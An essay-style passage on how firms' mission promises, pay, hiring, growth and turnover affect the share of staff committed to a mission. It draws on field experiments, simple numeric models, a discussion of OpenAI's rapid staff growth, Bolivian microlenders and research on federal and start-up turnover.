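The workers in the model know what the mission is when they decide how hard to work, but in a real firm they may find out months or years later. Suppose the firm secretly breaks its promise and π rises to 1.0. The matched workers still accept a bonus of 0.2 and supply an effort of 0.6, so the firm makes 0.48, compared with 0.36 if it had kept the promise and 0.30 if it had broken it openly. As long as the secret holds, any rise in π makes the breach profitable. A worker who later learns the truth will find that her real payoff was zero.

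Besley and Ghatak discuss this danger only informally. They expect a firm that might divert its mission to have trouble recruiting motivated workers, and they expect an unexpected change to demotivate existing staff. They recommend trustees who will safeguard the mission and a leader dedicated to it. But their model has no stage at which workers discover a breach, so it does not predict how long workers will keep working for a promise the firm has already dropped.

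A firm might also have made its promise without meaning it. Ghatak lists the credibility of an organization's commitment to its mission among the open questions. He describes a similar problem with ethical products. Once customers have paid extra for them, the firm has an incentive to save money by not behaving ethically. The risk to its reputation, independent auditors, or managers who care about the mission may deter it. An applicant can look up a firm's reputation or an auditor's report, but judging what its managers care about is much harder.

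Firms that intend to keep their promises have to pay higher bonuses when applicants cannot distinguish them from firms that do not. Suppose that half the firms making a certain promise are sincere, and that θ is 0.4 at those firms and 0.1 at the others. Applicants who cannot tell which firms are sincere will expect an average θ of 0.25. A sincere firm then has to pay a bonus of 0.275 instead of 0.2, and its profit falls from 0.36 to 0.28, unless it can prove that it is sincere.

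## Who applies when pay or mission changes

If people who believe in an employer's mission accept less money than others, the employer might find them by paying little. Policymakers often argue that keeping rewards low in public services means only people who care about the work will apply. An employer that raises its pay may worry that the extra money will attract people who don't care about its mission, or even put off those who do.

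Economists have tested this by varying the terms on which real employers advertise jobs. Three large experiments, in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, produced conflicting results. Each showed the more generous terms to people chosen at random, so any systematic difference between the applicants should be due to the terms.

### Three recruitment drives

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents to look for gaps in public services in some of the country's most marginalized municipalities. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, compared the 2,254 applicants who took the government's three-hour exam on intelligence, personality and motivation.

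Applicants at the higher-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and did better on the intelligence test. They also scored about an eighth of a standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service. But about 51 percent had done charity work in the past year, compared with 60 percent at the other sites. The share who had volunteered was about the same at both groups of sites.

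Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the higher wage did not harm motivation, but their results are mixed enough to leave some doubt. Anyone can agree with a statement about civic duty, while charity work takes time or money. Candidates who scored high on the questionnaire were also no more likely than the rest to take the job.

In Uganda, higher advertised pay discouraged the people who would have made the best recruits. The development organization BRAC was recruiting village health promoters, whose work combines health advice with some selling. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings that BRAC advertised. Women took higher earnings as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those with a strong wish to help others were less likely to apply. The most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

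According to BRAC's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno tested what 6,845 women believed about the job and studied whether 4,863 others applied. Advertising higher earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill each vacancy. An employer that judged its advertisements by the number of replies would have considered the higher advertised earnings a success.

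The Zambian experiment varied career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 the government created a new post, the community health assistant, and planned to hire two for each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues designed two recruitment posters that differed only in the benefits they listed (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). In half of the 48 districts, the poster advertised the chance to "boost your career" and perhaps become a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, it advertised the chance to serve the community.

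Neither poster mentioned pay, which was the same everywhere, but promotion could bring a large raise. Starting pay was $290 a month for a community health assistant and $530 for a nurse. The ministry's director of human resources was uneasy about recruits who would see themselves as civil servants, and asked Ashraf and her colleagues, "Will they be connected to the community?"

Results for the 1,585 candidates who came for interviews partly supported his concern. Those from the career districts had better exam results, and 25 percent of them hoped for a higher-ranked job, compared with 19 percent in the community districts. They also had a lower average score for prosociality (2.34 against 2.51), which combined whether candidates expected to stay in the community with how closely they identified with it. This difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance,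 though Ashraf and colleagues treat it as evidence that career prospects attract less prosocial people.

Any gap had disappeared by the time the government hired anyone. In each community, a panel of five local people and health officials chose two candidates. Ashraf and colleagues compared the panels' choices with 1,000 simulations in which each community picked two candidates at random.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
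|---|---|---|
| Exam score: panel's choice | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Exam score: random choice | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Hoping for a higher-ranked job: panel's choice | 36% | 25% |
| Hoping for a higher-ranked job: random choice | 27% | 19% |
| Prosociality: panel's choice | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Prosociality: random choice | 2.46 | 2.54 |

The recruits from the career districts were therefore more able and more ambitious than the others, and just as prosocial. Over 18 months they visited 29 percent more households, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in the communities they served. All the recruits had learned the same facts about promotion during a year of training, so the difference in performance probably reflects the kind of people each poster attracted. The recruits from the career districts were no more likely than the others to leave, and by 2019 only 5 of the 307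 health assistants had applied for the further training that promotion required.

### Why the results differ

The three jobs differed in many ways, so no single explanation is certain. One important difference may be what applicants learned from the offer. The women in Uganda used the advertised earnings as a clue to the job's purpose. An agent working for the government in a very poor Mexican municipality is plainly there to help, whatever the salary, so applicants there may have learned less from the wage. Dal Bó and colleagues considered whether applicants draw conclusions from the wage, but left this out of their main analysis.

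In Zambia, the career poster led recruits to expect a more rewarding job without making it seem much less useful. When they arrived at the training school, recruits divided 50 beans among cards describing possible benefits of the job. Those from the career districts put 38 percent more beans on career opportunities than the other recruits did, and fewer on serving the community, but both groups still ranked service first.

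Interviewers cannot choose people who never apply because they have misread the job. But if higher pay only adds people who are indifferent to the mission, a good interviewer can still find those who care about it. In Mexico, the higher wage increased the number of applicants per site who scored high on public service motivation, so an employer who could recognize them would have had more to choose from.

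The Zambian panels managed this without paying much attention to prosociality. A candidate with one of the three best exam results in her community was 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be the panel's choice, while being among the three most prosocial added only 3 to 7 points. Ashraf and colleagues explain why choosing able people also brought in caring ones. A person applies if the job's pay plus the value she places on helping the community exceeds what she could get elsewhere. An able person has better alternatives, so she will apply only if she cares a lot.

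A simplified version of their model ignores the effort of applying and the risk of rejection. Suppose helping the community is worth between 0 and 5 to each person, in the same units as pay. The table shows how much it must be worth to people with different alternatives before they will apply.

| Could earn elsewhere | Job pays 10 | Job pays 12 | Job pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any amount | any amount | any amount |
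| 14 | at least 4 | at least 2 | any amount |
| 16 | will not apply | at least 4 | any amount |

When a firm raises pay from 10 to 12, people who could earn 14 elsewhere can care less about its mission and still want to apply, so the average applicant may care less. But the raise also attracts some people able enough to earn 16 elsewhere, who apply only if they care a lot about the mission. A firm that hires the most able applicants will therefore get people who care about the mission, even if it never asks them about it.

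In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, higher pay makes the average applicant less motivated if motivation is unrelated to earning power. It can have the opposite effect if the people who care most about public service also have the best offers elsewhere, which Dal Bó and colleagues think was the case in Mexico. The same pay rise could therefore improve the applicant pool in one labour market and worsen it in another.

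How the employer chooses among applicants also matters. The Mexican government set a minimum score on the intelligence test and then picked at random among candidates who passed, within bands of intelligence and wage, so its offers did not favour motivated candidates. The Zambian panels chose the best candidates they could find, but this had only a small effect on prosociality. In the career districts, the people they chose scored about a ninth of a standard deviation higher than randomly chosen applicants would have.

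Self-selection also brought in qualities that nobody had measured. The measures that best predicted performance accounted for 44 percent of the difference in household visits between the two groups of Zambian recruits, so interviewers who relied on those measures could not have made up for a poster that attracted the wrong people. Changes in recruitment do not always have such effects. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered for public services in Sierra Leone, while recruitment made little difference.

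### Advertising a mission

An employer can also tell applicants about its purpose without changing pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) tested this in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, using a field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers. Advertising the work as socially oriented brought the firm 25 percent more applicants, about as many as a 36 percent wage increase would have brought. The comparison is plausible because in Mexico, a wage a third higher brought 26 percent more applicants per site, although the increase in applicants was not statistically significant.

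The social message attracted people who were more productive, did better work and valued their free time more highly. People who value their free time highly are expensive to hire with money alone, so these recruits resemble the able Zambians who applied because they cared. Hedblom and colleagues also found that the message and higher wages worked better together than separately, so a firm with plenty of money has reason to offer high pay and advertise its mission as well. In Besley and Ghatak's matching model, a mission lets the firm pay smaller bonuses. This is compatible with Hedblom and colleagues' finding, because the model concerns how a firm rewards people for success, while their finding concerns how many and what sort of people it can hire.

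Some workers will accept less pay from an employer they think well of. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments, recruiting workers for a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for small payments, and for a real start-up on Elance, an online marketplace for freelancers. Telling workers about the employer's social responsibility reduced the pay they required. Optimist Daily's *Companies that do well for the world pay less for top talent* (2016), which seems to describe one of these experiments, reports that wage bids fell by 44 percent.

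That is a large discount, but a freelancer who offers it on one short job gives up much less than an employee who takes a lower salary for years. The workers also didn't have to find out whether the employer's claims were true. The result suggests that a good reputation can lower a firm's wage bill, whether or not the firm deserves it.

In Carpenter and Gong's election experiment, students who worked for their own candidate completed about a quarter more letters than students with no strong preference, but working for the opponent reduced output by more than that. An employer may therefore gain more by keeping out people who dislike its mission than by finding people who love it.

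Given the choice, most of the mismatched students would never have applied for that work. In an ordinary labour market, low pay would keep most such people away, but high pay might attract them. Paying them by output could then make up much of the shortfall, since payment by the letter closed more than two-thirds of the gap between matched and mismatched students. The mismatched students wrote more letters when paid this way, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the payment changed anyone's politics.

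Workers also seem to care about what their employer believes. *What drives motivated agents* reports an experiment in which people could work for a mission they supported, and their effort depended mostly on whether the employer supported it too. If this holds in firms, a promise will motivate employees less if they suspect that managers made it to attract recruits.

### When the firm grows rich

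Suppose a firm makes a costly promise while it is small and pays modestly. People with better offers elsewhere will join only for something besides money, and for some of them that will be the promise. If the firm later becomes very profitable and pays more than its competitors, as in the last column of the table, it will also attract people who would have come without the promise. People who believe in the promise may still apply, perhaps in larger numbers than before, but the firm can no longer identify them by hiring the ablest candidates, as the Zambian panels did. It would have to judge directly whether applicants believe in the promise, when all of them have good reason to say they do. How much this changes the workforce depends on how fast the firm hires.

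High pay can also attract candidates to jobs they would otherwise turn down. The Mexican government assigned jobs to municipalities at random, so some candidates got offers far from home. Among the candidates it reached, about 80 percent accepted a job within 100 kilometres. For jobs more than 200 kilometres away, only 25 percent accepted at the lower wage, but about 80 percent accepted at the higher one. If a broken promise deters applicants as a long journey does, a rich firm can still fill its vacancies by paying more, and its managers may not see from their recruitment figures that the promise mattered to anyone.

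High salaries might even repel applicants who believe in the firm's promise, as in Uganda, if they took the pay as a sign that the firm cared more about money. This seems less likely at a famous company, because applicants can read about it in the news and talk to people who work there, so they have less need to guess its purpose from the salary.

These jobs differ greatly from highly paid research, however. About 70 percent of the Zambian candidates were farmers, only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and the online tasks were short. The experimenters also measured general goodwill or support for a broad cause, not belief in a particular promise. A pay rise of a third can change the life of someone with little income, but a researcher with several lucrative offers may hardly notice the same rise, and can afford to turn down a firm whose conduct she dislikes.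 The table leaves out both possibilities, because in it an extra unit of pay is always worth the same and nobody dislikes the job's purpose. High pay may therefore be less likely to outweigh convictions among such researchers than among village health workers.

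## How hiring and growth change the share of believers

Believers can become a minority in a firm even if none of them leave, because the firm may hire enough people who don't share their belief. A simple calculation, with invented numbers for the staff's beliefs and departures, illustrates how fast this can happen.

### An accounting model

Let b be the share of employees who believe in a certain promise at the start of a year, and q the share of believers among the people hired that year. The firm grows at a rate g, which is 1 if its staff doubles. During the year a fraction d_B of the believers and a fraction d_O of the other employees leave. The firm has to replace these people as well as grow, so for each employee it had at the start it must hire

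h = g + b·d_B + (1 − b)·d_O

new ones. The share of believers at the end of the year is then

[b(1 − d_B) + hq] / (1 + g)

The numerator adds the believers who stayed to those who joined, and the denominator is the size of the staff relative to a year earlier. This assumes for now that nobody changes their mind.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 60 of whom are believers, but only 20 percent of its new hires are believers. If 15 percent of each group leaves during the year, 51 believers and 34 others remain. To double in size, the firm must hire 115 people, of whom 23 are believers. It ends the year with 74 believers among 200 employees, or 37 percent.

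The table continues this example for three years and compares it with a firm that doesn't grow. It also shows what happens if believers leave at twice the rate of their colleagues.

| Share of believers | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, 15% of everyone leaves | 60% | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| No growth, 30% of believers and 15% of others leave | 60% | 47% | 37% | 30% |
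| Staff doubles yearly, 15% of everyone leaves | 60% | 37% | 27% | 23% |
| Staff doubles yearly, 30% of believers and 15% of others leave | 60% | 33% | 24% | 20% |

In the first year, the share of believers falls much more in a firm that doubles in size with ordinary departures than in one that isn't growing but has an exodus of believers. In a firm that is already doubling, an exodus lowers the share by less than 4 more percentage points. Growth can therefore dilute a commitment without any unusual departures, and an outsider who watches only departures may miss most of the change.

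In the growing firm, the number of believers rises from 60 to 74, or to 67 if they leave at the higher rate, but their share of the staff falls. Whether the promise becomes safer or weaker depends on how the staff protect it. The larger number may be enough if it takes a dozen experts to notice a breach and object, but the smaller share matters more if managers keep the promise because breaking it would anger most of the staff.

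When everyone leaves at the same rate d, the gap between the share of believers on the staff and their share among new hires shrinks each year to (1 − d)/(1 + g) of its previous size. This fraction is also the proportion of the staff who were there a year earlier. It is 85 percent in the firm that doesn't grow, where half the gap disappears in a little over four years, and 42.5 percent in the firm that doubles, where half disappears in about ten months. Growth determines how fast the staff come to resemble the new hires, but the share of believers ends up at q in both firms.

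If believers keep leaving at 30 percent a year, their share eventually drops below q. It settles at about 11 percent without growth and 18 percent with constant doubling, though no firm can double for long. The growing firm ends up with a larger share because more of its staff are recent hires, who have had less time to leave. Growth pulls the share of believers towards their share among new hires, so it is not harmful in itself and would raise the share in a firm that had already lost most of its believers.

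If everyone leaves at the same rate, 60 percent of new hires must be believers to keep the share at 60 percent, however fast the firm grows. If believers leave at twice the rate of others, they must make up 75 percent of new hires at the firm that isn't growing and 63 percent at the firm that doubles. Either target would be hard to reach if only one in five suitable applicants believes in the promise.

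### OpenAI after 2023

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has grown even faster than the firm in the example. It had about 770 employees in November 2023, when most of them backed its chief executive against the board, and about 1,700 roughly a year later. The figures come from Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article about Miles Brundage's resignation from the company.

Even if nobody had left in that time, 930 of the 1,700 employees, or 55 percent, would have been new. Obsolete notes that most people at OpenAI were now different from those who had rallied behind the slogan that the company was "nothing without its people", then describes the departures of safety staff. Those departures matter for other reasons, but they weren't needed to make newcomers a majority.

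With OpenAI's growth rate and the same invented figures for belief, the share of believers would fall from 60 to 38 percent if nobody left, to 35 percent if 15 percent of everyone left, and to 32 percent if believers left at twice that rate. The results are close because the company hired so many people.

A headcount gives g but not b or q, so it cannot show whether belief in OpenAI's promises declined. The success of ChatGPT may have attracted people who mainly wanted a famous, well-paying employer, but it may also have attracted people who worried about the technology and wanted to work where they could affect it. If the newcomers cared more than the existing staff about a particular promise, growth would have strengthened support for it. Unless believers and others left at very different rates, the share of believers in the firm moved at least 55 percent of the way from the old staff's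 level to the new hires' level within about a year.

Obsolete also gives a rough count of departures over a longer period. Brundage co-authored four papers from 2019 and 2020, which listed 29 authors then at OpenAI, possibly counting some people more than once. Only five were still there when he resigned. That is a loss of roughly 30 percent a year, the rate for believers in the worse case above. But people who wrote papers with a policy researcher are not typical of the staff, and some of them left to found Anthropic, a competing AI developer. Without a comparable figure for other employees, this count doesn't show whether believers left faster than the rest.

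The accounting model also treats all employees alike, although a newcomer cannot fully replace someone who helped write the promise and remembers its purpose. In a company where more than half the staff joined within a year, many employees will know about earlier promises only from documents or colleagues.

### When departures change who applies

So far q has been fixed, but it depends partly on what applicants hear about the firm. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that its nonprofit status had been part of what attracted him. He was concerned at first, but felt better partly because so many colleagues had already raised the same concerns. He wrote that he was pleased to work with "dozens of colleagues who also care deeply about the impact of AI". A visible commitment had helped draw him to OpenAI, and other believers helped keep him there when that commitment seemed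 in doubt. Three dozen such colleagues would have been hard to overlook in a small organization, but would make up only about 2 percent of a staff of 1,700.

An employee who leaves because the firm neglects a promise has to decide whether to say so publicly. According to Obsolete, public criticism puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other people who care about safety from applying. This matters little if the leaders would never have listened to such people, but if they might have, the criticism could deprive the company of the employees most likely to persuade them.

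Suppose that, in the model, believers leave the doubling firm at 30 percent a year and their criticism reduces the share of believers among new hires from 20 to 10 percent. The share on the staff then falls to 27 percent instead of 33. The loss of discouraged applicants lowers it by about 6 percentage points, while the higher rate of departure lowers it by fewer than 4. In the firm that isn't growing, the departures lower the share by about 7 points and the loss of applicants by only about 2, because that firm hires far fewer people. At least in numbers, a bad reputation among potential recruits is therefore a greater risk to a fast-growing firm than the resignations themselves.

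Criticism may also attract some applicants. A person who thinks a company is neglecting a promise may join to change that, especially if she believes the company will be important whether or not she works there. In his farewell message, Brundage gave people a reason to join by telling colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared deeply about its mission and were committed to careful decisions about what to develop and release. In a separate post, he wrote that culture mattered particularly at the leading AI developers because regulation determined so few of their decisions.

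### Teaching the newcomers

New hires who don't believe in a promise may come to believe in it later. In the doubling firm with ordinary departures, only 37 percent of the staff are believers after a year. To bring that share back to 60 percent, the firm would have to convert more than a third of its non-believers. The firm that isn't growing would have to convert only 13 percent of its non-believers, because its share of believers fell only to 54 percent.

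The growing firm also has fewer believers for each newcomer it needs to convince. Of its 115 newcomers, 92 don't believe in the promise, nearly two for each of the 51 believers who stayed. In the firm that doesn't grow, only 12 newcomers need convincing, so there are about four of those believers for each one. A firm that grows this fast may need a written rule or a training course to teach a custom that newcomers used to pick up by working beside experienced staff.

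Ordinary persuasion between colleagues works in both directions. Suppose an employee's chance of changing sides during a year is half the share of colleagues who disagree with her. With 74 believers and 126 others, about 23 people would switch each way, and the share of believers would stay at 37 percent. Socialization helps a promise survive only if something favours the promise, such as managers who defend it, training that explains it, or arguments that most people find convincing.

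J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll have used computer simulations to study how hiring, socialization and turnover interact. They published a first model in a 1991 article, *Keeping the Faith*, and developed it in a book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021, first published in 2006). Each simulated employee has an enculturation level, which measures how far that person has taken on the organization's culture, rather than being simply a believer or a non-believer. The level changes over time as other people influence the employee.

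The simulations in *The Dynamics of Cultural Influence Networks* (2002) focus on how colleagues influence one another. Every member influences every other member, but some have more influence than others. The influence two members have on each other depends on how similar they are, so it changes as their enculturation levels change. Harrison and Carroll varied the organization's size, how selectively it hired, and its turnover rate.

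In these simulations, the network of influence reached an equilibrium and fluctuated only slightly around it as people came and went, so an organization can have a stable culture despite constant turnover. Harrison and Carroll also compared setting people's initial influence on one another at random with setting it by the cohort in which they had joined. When it depended on the cohort, higher turnover made the network stronger and spread influence more evenly among members.

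A firm's culture could be stable even after most of its staff had stopped caring about a particular commitment, because the equilibrium concerns who influences whom. The accounting model also reaches a steady state, at 11 percent believers in one of the cases above. To find out whether a commitment survives, a researcher has to know both what people in the stable organization believe and how strongly they influence one another.

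Harrison and Carroll also applied their model to mergers, in which two workforces with different cultures become one. The strongest effects came from selective hiring, socialization by management, and what they call alienation, the degree to which people who don't fit in choose to leave. Carroll explained this to LaPlante (2006), who wrote about the book for Stanford's business school. Management can socialize employees through training, bonuses and company retreats. Alienation may happen because colleagues or managers ignore someone or give her unpleasant assignments until she quits.

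Managers have a good deal of control over all of these and can use them to weaken a promise as easily as to support it. A chief executive who wanted to drop a costly commitment could hire people with no interest in it, reward work that conflicted with it and leave its defenders out of meetings. If believers then resigned, d_B in the accounting model would rise because of what management did, but personnel records would list the departures as voluntary.

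Carroll urged caution about the finding on alienation because it rests on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. He added that alienation was only one of several effective ways to combine two cultures, and that managers might prefer the others. A merger also differs from ordinary growth because it brings together two groups who may each be attached to their own way of working, while new recruits arrive one at a time and mostly expect to adapt.

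### Two lenders in Bolivia

Two Bolivian lenders, Banco Solidario (known as BancoSol) and Caja Los Andes, were among the first commercial microfinance organizations, which lend small sums to poor people and try to make a profit. They had to recruit for work that had hardly existed before, and their staff had to care about both serving poor customers and getting the loans repaid. Battilana and Dorado (2010), in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, compared how the two lenders tried to maintain both aims.

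BancoSol and Los Andes had no experienced microfinance loan officers to hire. According to SSIR's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor*, politically radical social workers had not expected to work in a bank, and bankers had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded public market. BancoSol recruited people with experience in social work or banking, and the two groups came into conflict. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them itself.

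In terms of the accounting model, BancoSol hired believers, but many of them believed in only half of the bank's mission. Los Andes hired people with few fixed ideas about either half and relied on converting them. A firm with a low q can therefore still build a committed staff if it trains newcomers thoroughly, and if a firm hires people with strong convictions, those convictions may clash.

Battilana and Dorado conclude that an organization with two such aims needs a common identity that balances them, or its members may form rival groups. They regard hiring and socialization as crucial early ways to create that identity, but found limits to how far either could reduce the tension between the aims. A comparison of two lenders cannot separate the effects of hiring from those of the lenders' other differences, including their managers and histories. It does suggest that counting a firm's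 believers is not enough if they believe in different parts of its mission.

An earlier study, *BancoSol el reto del crecimiento en organizaciones de microfinanzas* (1996), examined why BancoSol's average loan had become larger as the bank grew rapidly, a possible sign that it was turning to better-off customers. The study concluded that the bank had not drifted from its mission, because it still concentrated on small loans to people running tiny businesses. Growth did put pressure on the bank's informal culture, and the bank gradually developed more formal structures.

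BancoSol thus kept its commitment to small borrowers through a period in which it lost its original way of working. One likely reason is that small loans were its main product as well as its mission, so even employees who cared only about profit had a reason to keep making them. Those employees would have had no such reason to keep a promise to refrain from something profitable.

### Screening applicants for belief

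A firm that wants to keep a commitment while it grows could try to hire only people who believe in it. Suppose one in five otherwise suitable applicants is a believer, and an interview about the commitment lets through 90 percent of the believers and 30 percent of the others. Believers would then make up 43 percent of hires instead of 20 percent. If believers started at 60 percent of staff, and the firm doubled in size in a year while losing 15 percent of both groups, their share would fall to 50 percent with the interview and 37 percent without it.

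Some applicants may pass the interview just by reciting the mission. If applicants who don't believe in the promise learn the expected answers and 70 percent of them pass, only 24 percent of the hires will be believers, and their share of the staff will fall to 39 percent. The interview then achieves almost nothing, although managers may be more confident than before that everyone they hired is committed.

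Asking candidates about the firm's promises could even lower the share of believers among its hires. A believer who has thought hard about a promise may doubt that the firm is keeping it, and may say so in the interview. Someone who has only read the website has no such doubts. If interviewers prefer the smoother answer and pass 70 percent of believers but 80 percent of other candidates, believers will make up 18 percent of the hires, slightly less than if the firm had not asked.

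Interviewers who look for general enthusiasm about the mission may still hire people who do not care about the particular promise. In his farewell message, Brundage warned his colleagues that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink, and told them they had an obligation to speak up even when it was hard. An interview that selects people for agreeing with the company may do little to find employees who will object when the company goes wrong.

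Past conduct is harder to fake than an opinion, and the two can conflict, as they did among the Mexican applicants. An interviewer could ask a candidate for an AI safety job whether she had ever delayed a project over a risk, or turned down a better-paid position because she objected to the employer's work, and could check the answer with people who were there. Such questions would favour older candidates, because a recent graduate has had few chances to give anything up. A firm that hires mostly young people, as Los Andes did, would have to rely more on training.

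Interviewers' own beliefs also matter. Suppose believers on the staff recognize and prefer other believers, who make up 60 percent of the people they hire, while their colleagues ignore belief and hire 20 percent believers. If every employee does an equal share of the hiring and 60 percent of the staff are believers, 44 percent of new hires will be believers. The doubling firm would still have 51 percent believers after a year. But those employees would do the next year's hiring, and the share would keep falling until it settled at about a third. This may help explain why Battilana and Dorado found early hiring so important. The first employees soon become a small part of a growing staff, but they choose and train many of the later employees.

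Selective hiring also takes time. With the first set of pass rates, the firm would need to interview 274 otherwise suitable candidates to fill 115 jobs. If it didn't ask about the promise, it would need to interview only 115. If the firm didn't grow, it would need to interview only 36 people to fill 15 jobs. Managers who have to double the staff within a year will be under pressure to shorten the interviews or accept candidates they have doubts about, just when each year's hires have the greatest effect on the proportion of believers.

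## Who leaves when a firm changes course, and the effect on those who stay

In some of the invented firms above, believers left at twice the rate of their colleagues. Whether that is realistic depends on how much a poor match with an employer affects decisions to quit.

How well people fit their organization predicts whether they intend to quit better than it predicts whether they leave. Psychologists who pooled 43 samples with more than 34,000 people found a correlation of −0.29 between fit and intention to quit, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Ten samples with about 2,200 people recorded who actually left, and there the correlation with fit was only −0.13.

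Even a correlation that weak can mean a large difference in departures. Suppose half of a firm's staff fit it well, half fit it badly, and 15 percent of all staff leave. A correlation of −0.13 would mean that about 20 percent of the badly matched leave, compared with about 10 percent of the well matched. Believers who no longer fit a firm might therefore leave at twice the rate of those who still do. But the results varied so much between samples that fit probably makes no difference in some workplaces. The results also concern fit in general, and people who joined a firm because it suited them may react differently when it changes.

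### Start-ups that dropped their founders' model

Young technology firms are a good place to look for that reaction because many change a great deal within a few years. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied Silicon Valley firms, 101 of which reported their annual staff turnover for at least part of 1991 to 1995. They asked founders what organizational model they had in mind at the start, and current chief executives about the present one. They classified the answers on three dimensions: what ties employees to the firm (love of the company, interesting work or money), what it looks for in recruits (skills, potential or cultural fit), and how it controls their work (through peers, professional standards, formal rules or direct supervision).

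Firms whose model had changed lost more people. The simplest version of the analysis predicts annual turnover of about 7 percent for firms that changed on no dimension, 11 percent for one, 15 percent for two and 21 percent for all three. The sample average was 13 percent, close to the 15 percent assumed for the invented firms. The predicted gap between no change and complete change is about 14 percentage points. The article reports 3.92 because it subtracts the square roots of the predictions and then squares the difference, instead of squaring each one before subtracting. The link between change and turnover remained after the researchers allowed for each firm's age, size, industry and sources of finance.

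Turnover was higher in years when a firm changed its chief executive, but most of this effect disappeared once Baron and colleagues allowed for changes in the firm's model. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, likewise argue that changing the founder's model destabilizes a young firm more than replacing the founder with an outsider does. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of this research (2007), a new leader did not by itself significantly increase the risk that a firm would fail.

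Changing the model may have driven out more people when the first chief executive was still in charge, though the evidence for this was weak. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who stays on after abandoning an unwritten promise constantly reminds employees how far the firm has strayed.

The researchers considered two possibilities. Long-serving employees might be leaving because the firm was no longer the one they had joined, or recent recruits might be leaving because the firm's old reputation had attracted them and they arrived to find something else. The firms reported how long their current staff had been there, but not who had left. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was about 4.6 points lower, even after allowing for recent turnover. This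 suggests that mainly long-serving employees left, although the researchers call these results exploratory. If so, the firms were losing the people most likely to remember why the firms had made their early promises.

High turnover might also have caused the changes, since the researchers didn't know when each firm had changed its model. A chief executive who kept losing engineers might well try a different model. The interviews count against this explanation, because people often described changes in culture as divisive and nobody mentioned changing the model to reduce turnover.

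An employment model is closer to a promise to staff than to a promise to the public. Engineers lose something themselves if a start-up stops treating them as family, whereas employees lose nothing tangible when their company sells its customers' data. Baron and colleagues mention an intermediate case, in which some American health-care organizations began to evaluate and reward doctors by how many patients they saw. This conflicted with most doctors' idea of their role. The change caused bitterness and led some doctors to try to form unions, so leaving was not their only option.

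People who did not choose their employer are also more likely to leave it. Kim (2018) used US Census data to compare employees who joined technology companies through the purchase of their start-up with regular hires. The acquired employees left more often, which Kim attributes to a poor match with the new company. A firm that drops its founding purpose puts its early staff in much the same position, because they now work for an organization they never applied to.

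### Officials and executives

When the United States elects a new president, federal officials get new leaders whose aims may be very different from their own. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) followed the careers of 3.5 million federal employees between 1988 and 2011, leaving out political appointees and most of the defence establishment. They counted an agency as mismatched if experts considered it liberal and the president was a Republican, or conservative and the president was a Democrat.

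Most officials stayed, whoever was president. The exceptions were among the roughly 7,000 career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. About 7.7 percent of them left in an ordinary year and 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people. Their estimated departure rate over three years was 19.75 percent if there was no new president, their agency matched the president's politics and its work was high on his agenda. The estimate rose to 25.85 percent with a new president, a political mismatch and work that was a low priority.

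Bolton and colleagues use a formula to explain why senior people might react more. An official's satisfaction depends on her pay and on how far her agency's policy is from the one she wants. If the distance between her views and the president's is d, and her influence over policy is α (from 0 for none to 1 for complete control), the policy reduces her satisfaction by

(1 − α)²d²

multiplied by the weight she gives to policy. Suppose that d is 4 and that she can pull the policy halfway towards her own view, so α is 0.5. Ignoring the weight, the policy costs her 4. If the president's appointees stop consulting her, α falls to 0 and the cost rises to 16.

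She would bear the same cost of 16 if she resigned, because the researchers assume she would still care about the policy but have no influence over it from outside. Taken literally, the formula implies that disagreement alone gives her no reason to leave. While she has influence, she is better off by 12 if she stays. If she disagreed less, with d at 2, the gain would be only 3. Once she loses that influence, a slightly better salary elsewhere is enough to draw her away. A junior official had no influence to lose, so a new president changes little for her.

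Bolton and colleagues nevertheless expect disagreement itself to push people out. That requires an official to mind a bad policy more when she has to carry it out herself, which seems likely but isn't in the formula. If both effects matter in companies, a believer who has lost an argument but still takes part in decisions may stay, while a competitor will find it much easier to hire one whom managers have stopped consulting.

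Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found no such pattern when they matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*. Political appointees changed with each president, but they found no political cycles in the civil service. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the increase that Bolton and colleagues found was mostly among a few thousand senior officials and would be hard to see in an average for the whole service. Spenkuch and colleagues also report that a sizable share of officials disagree with their political leaders at any given time, so many people evidently tolerate working under leaders with different aims.

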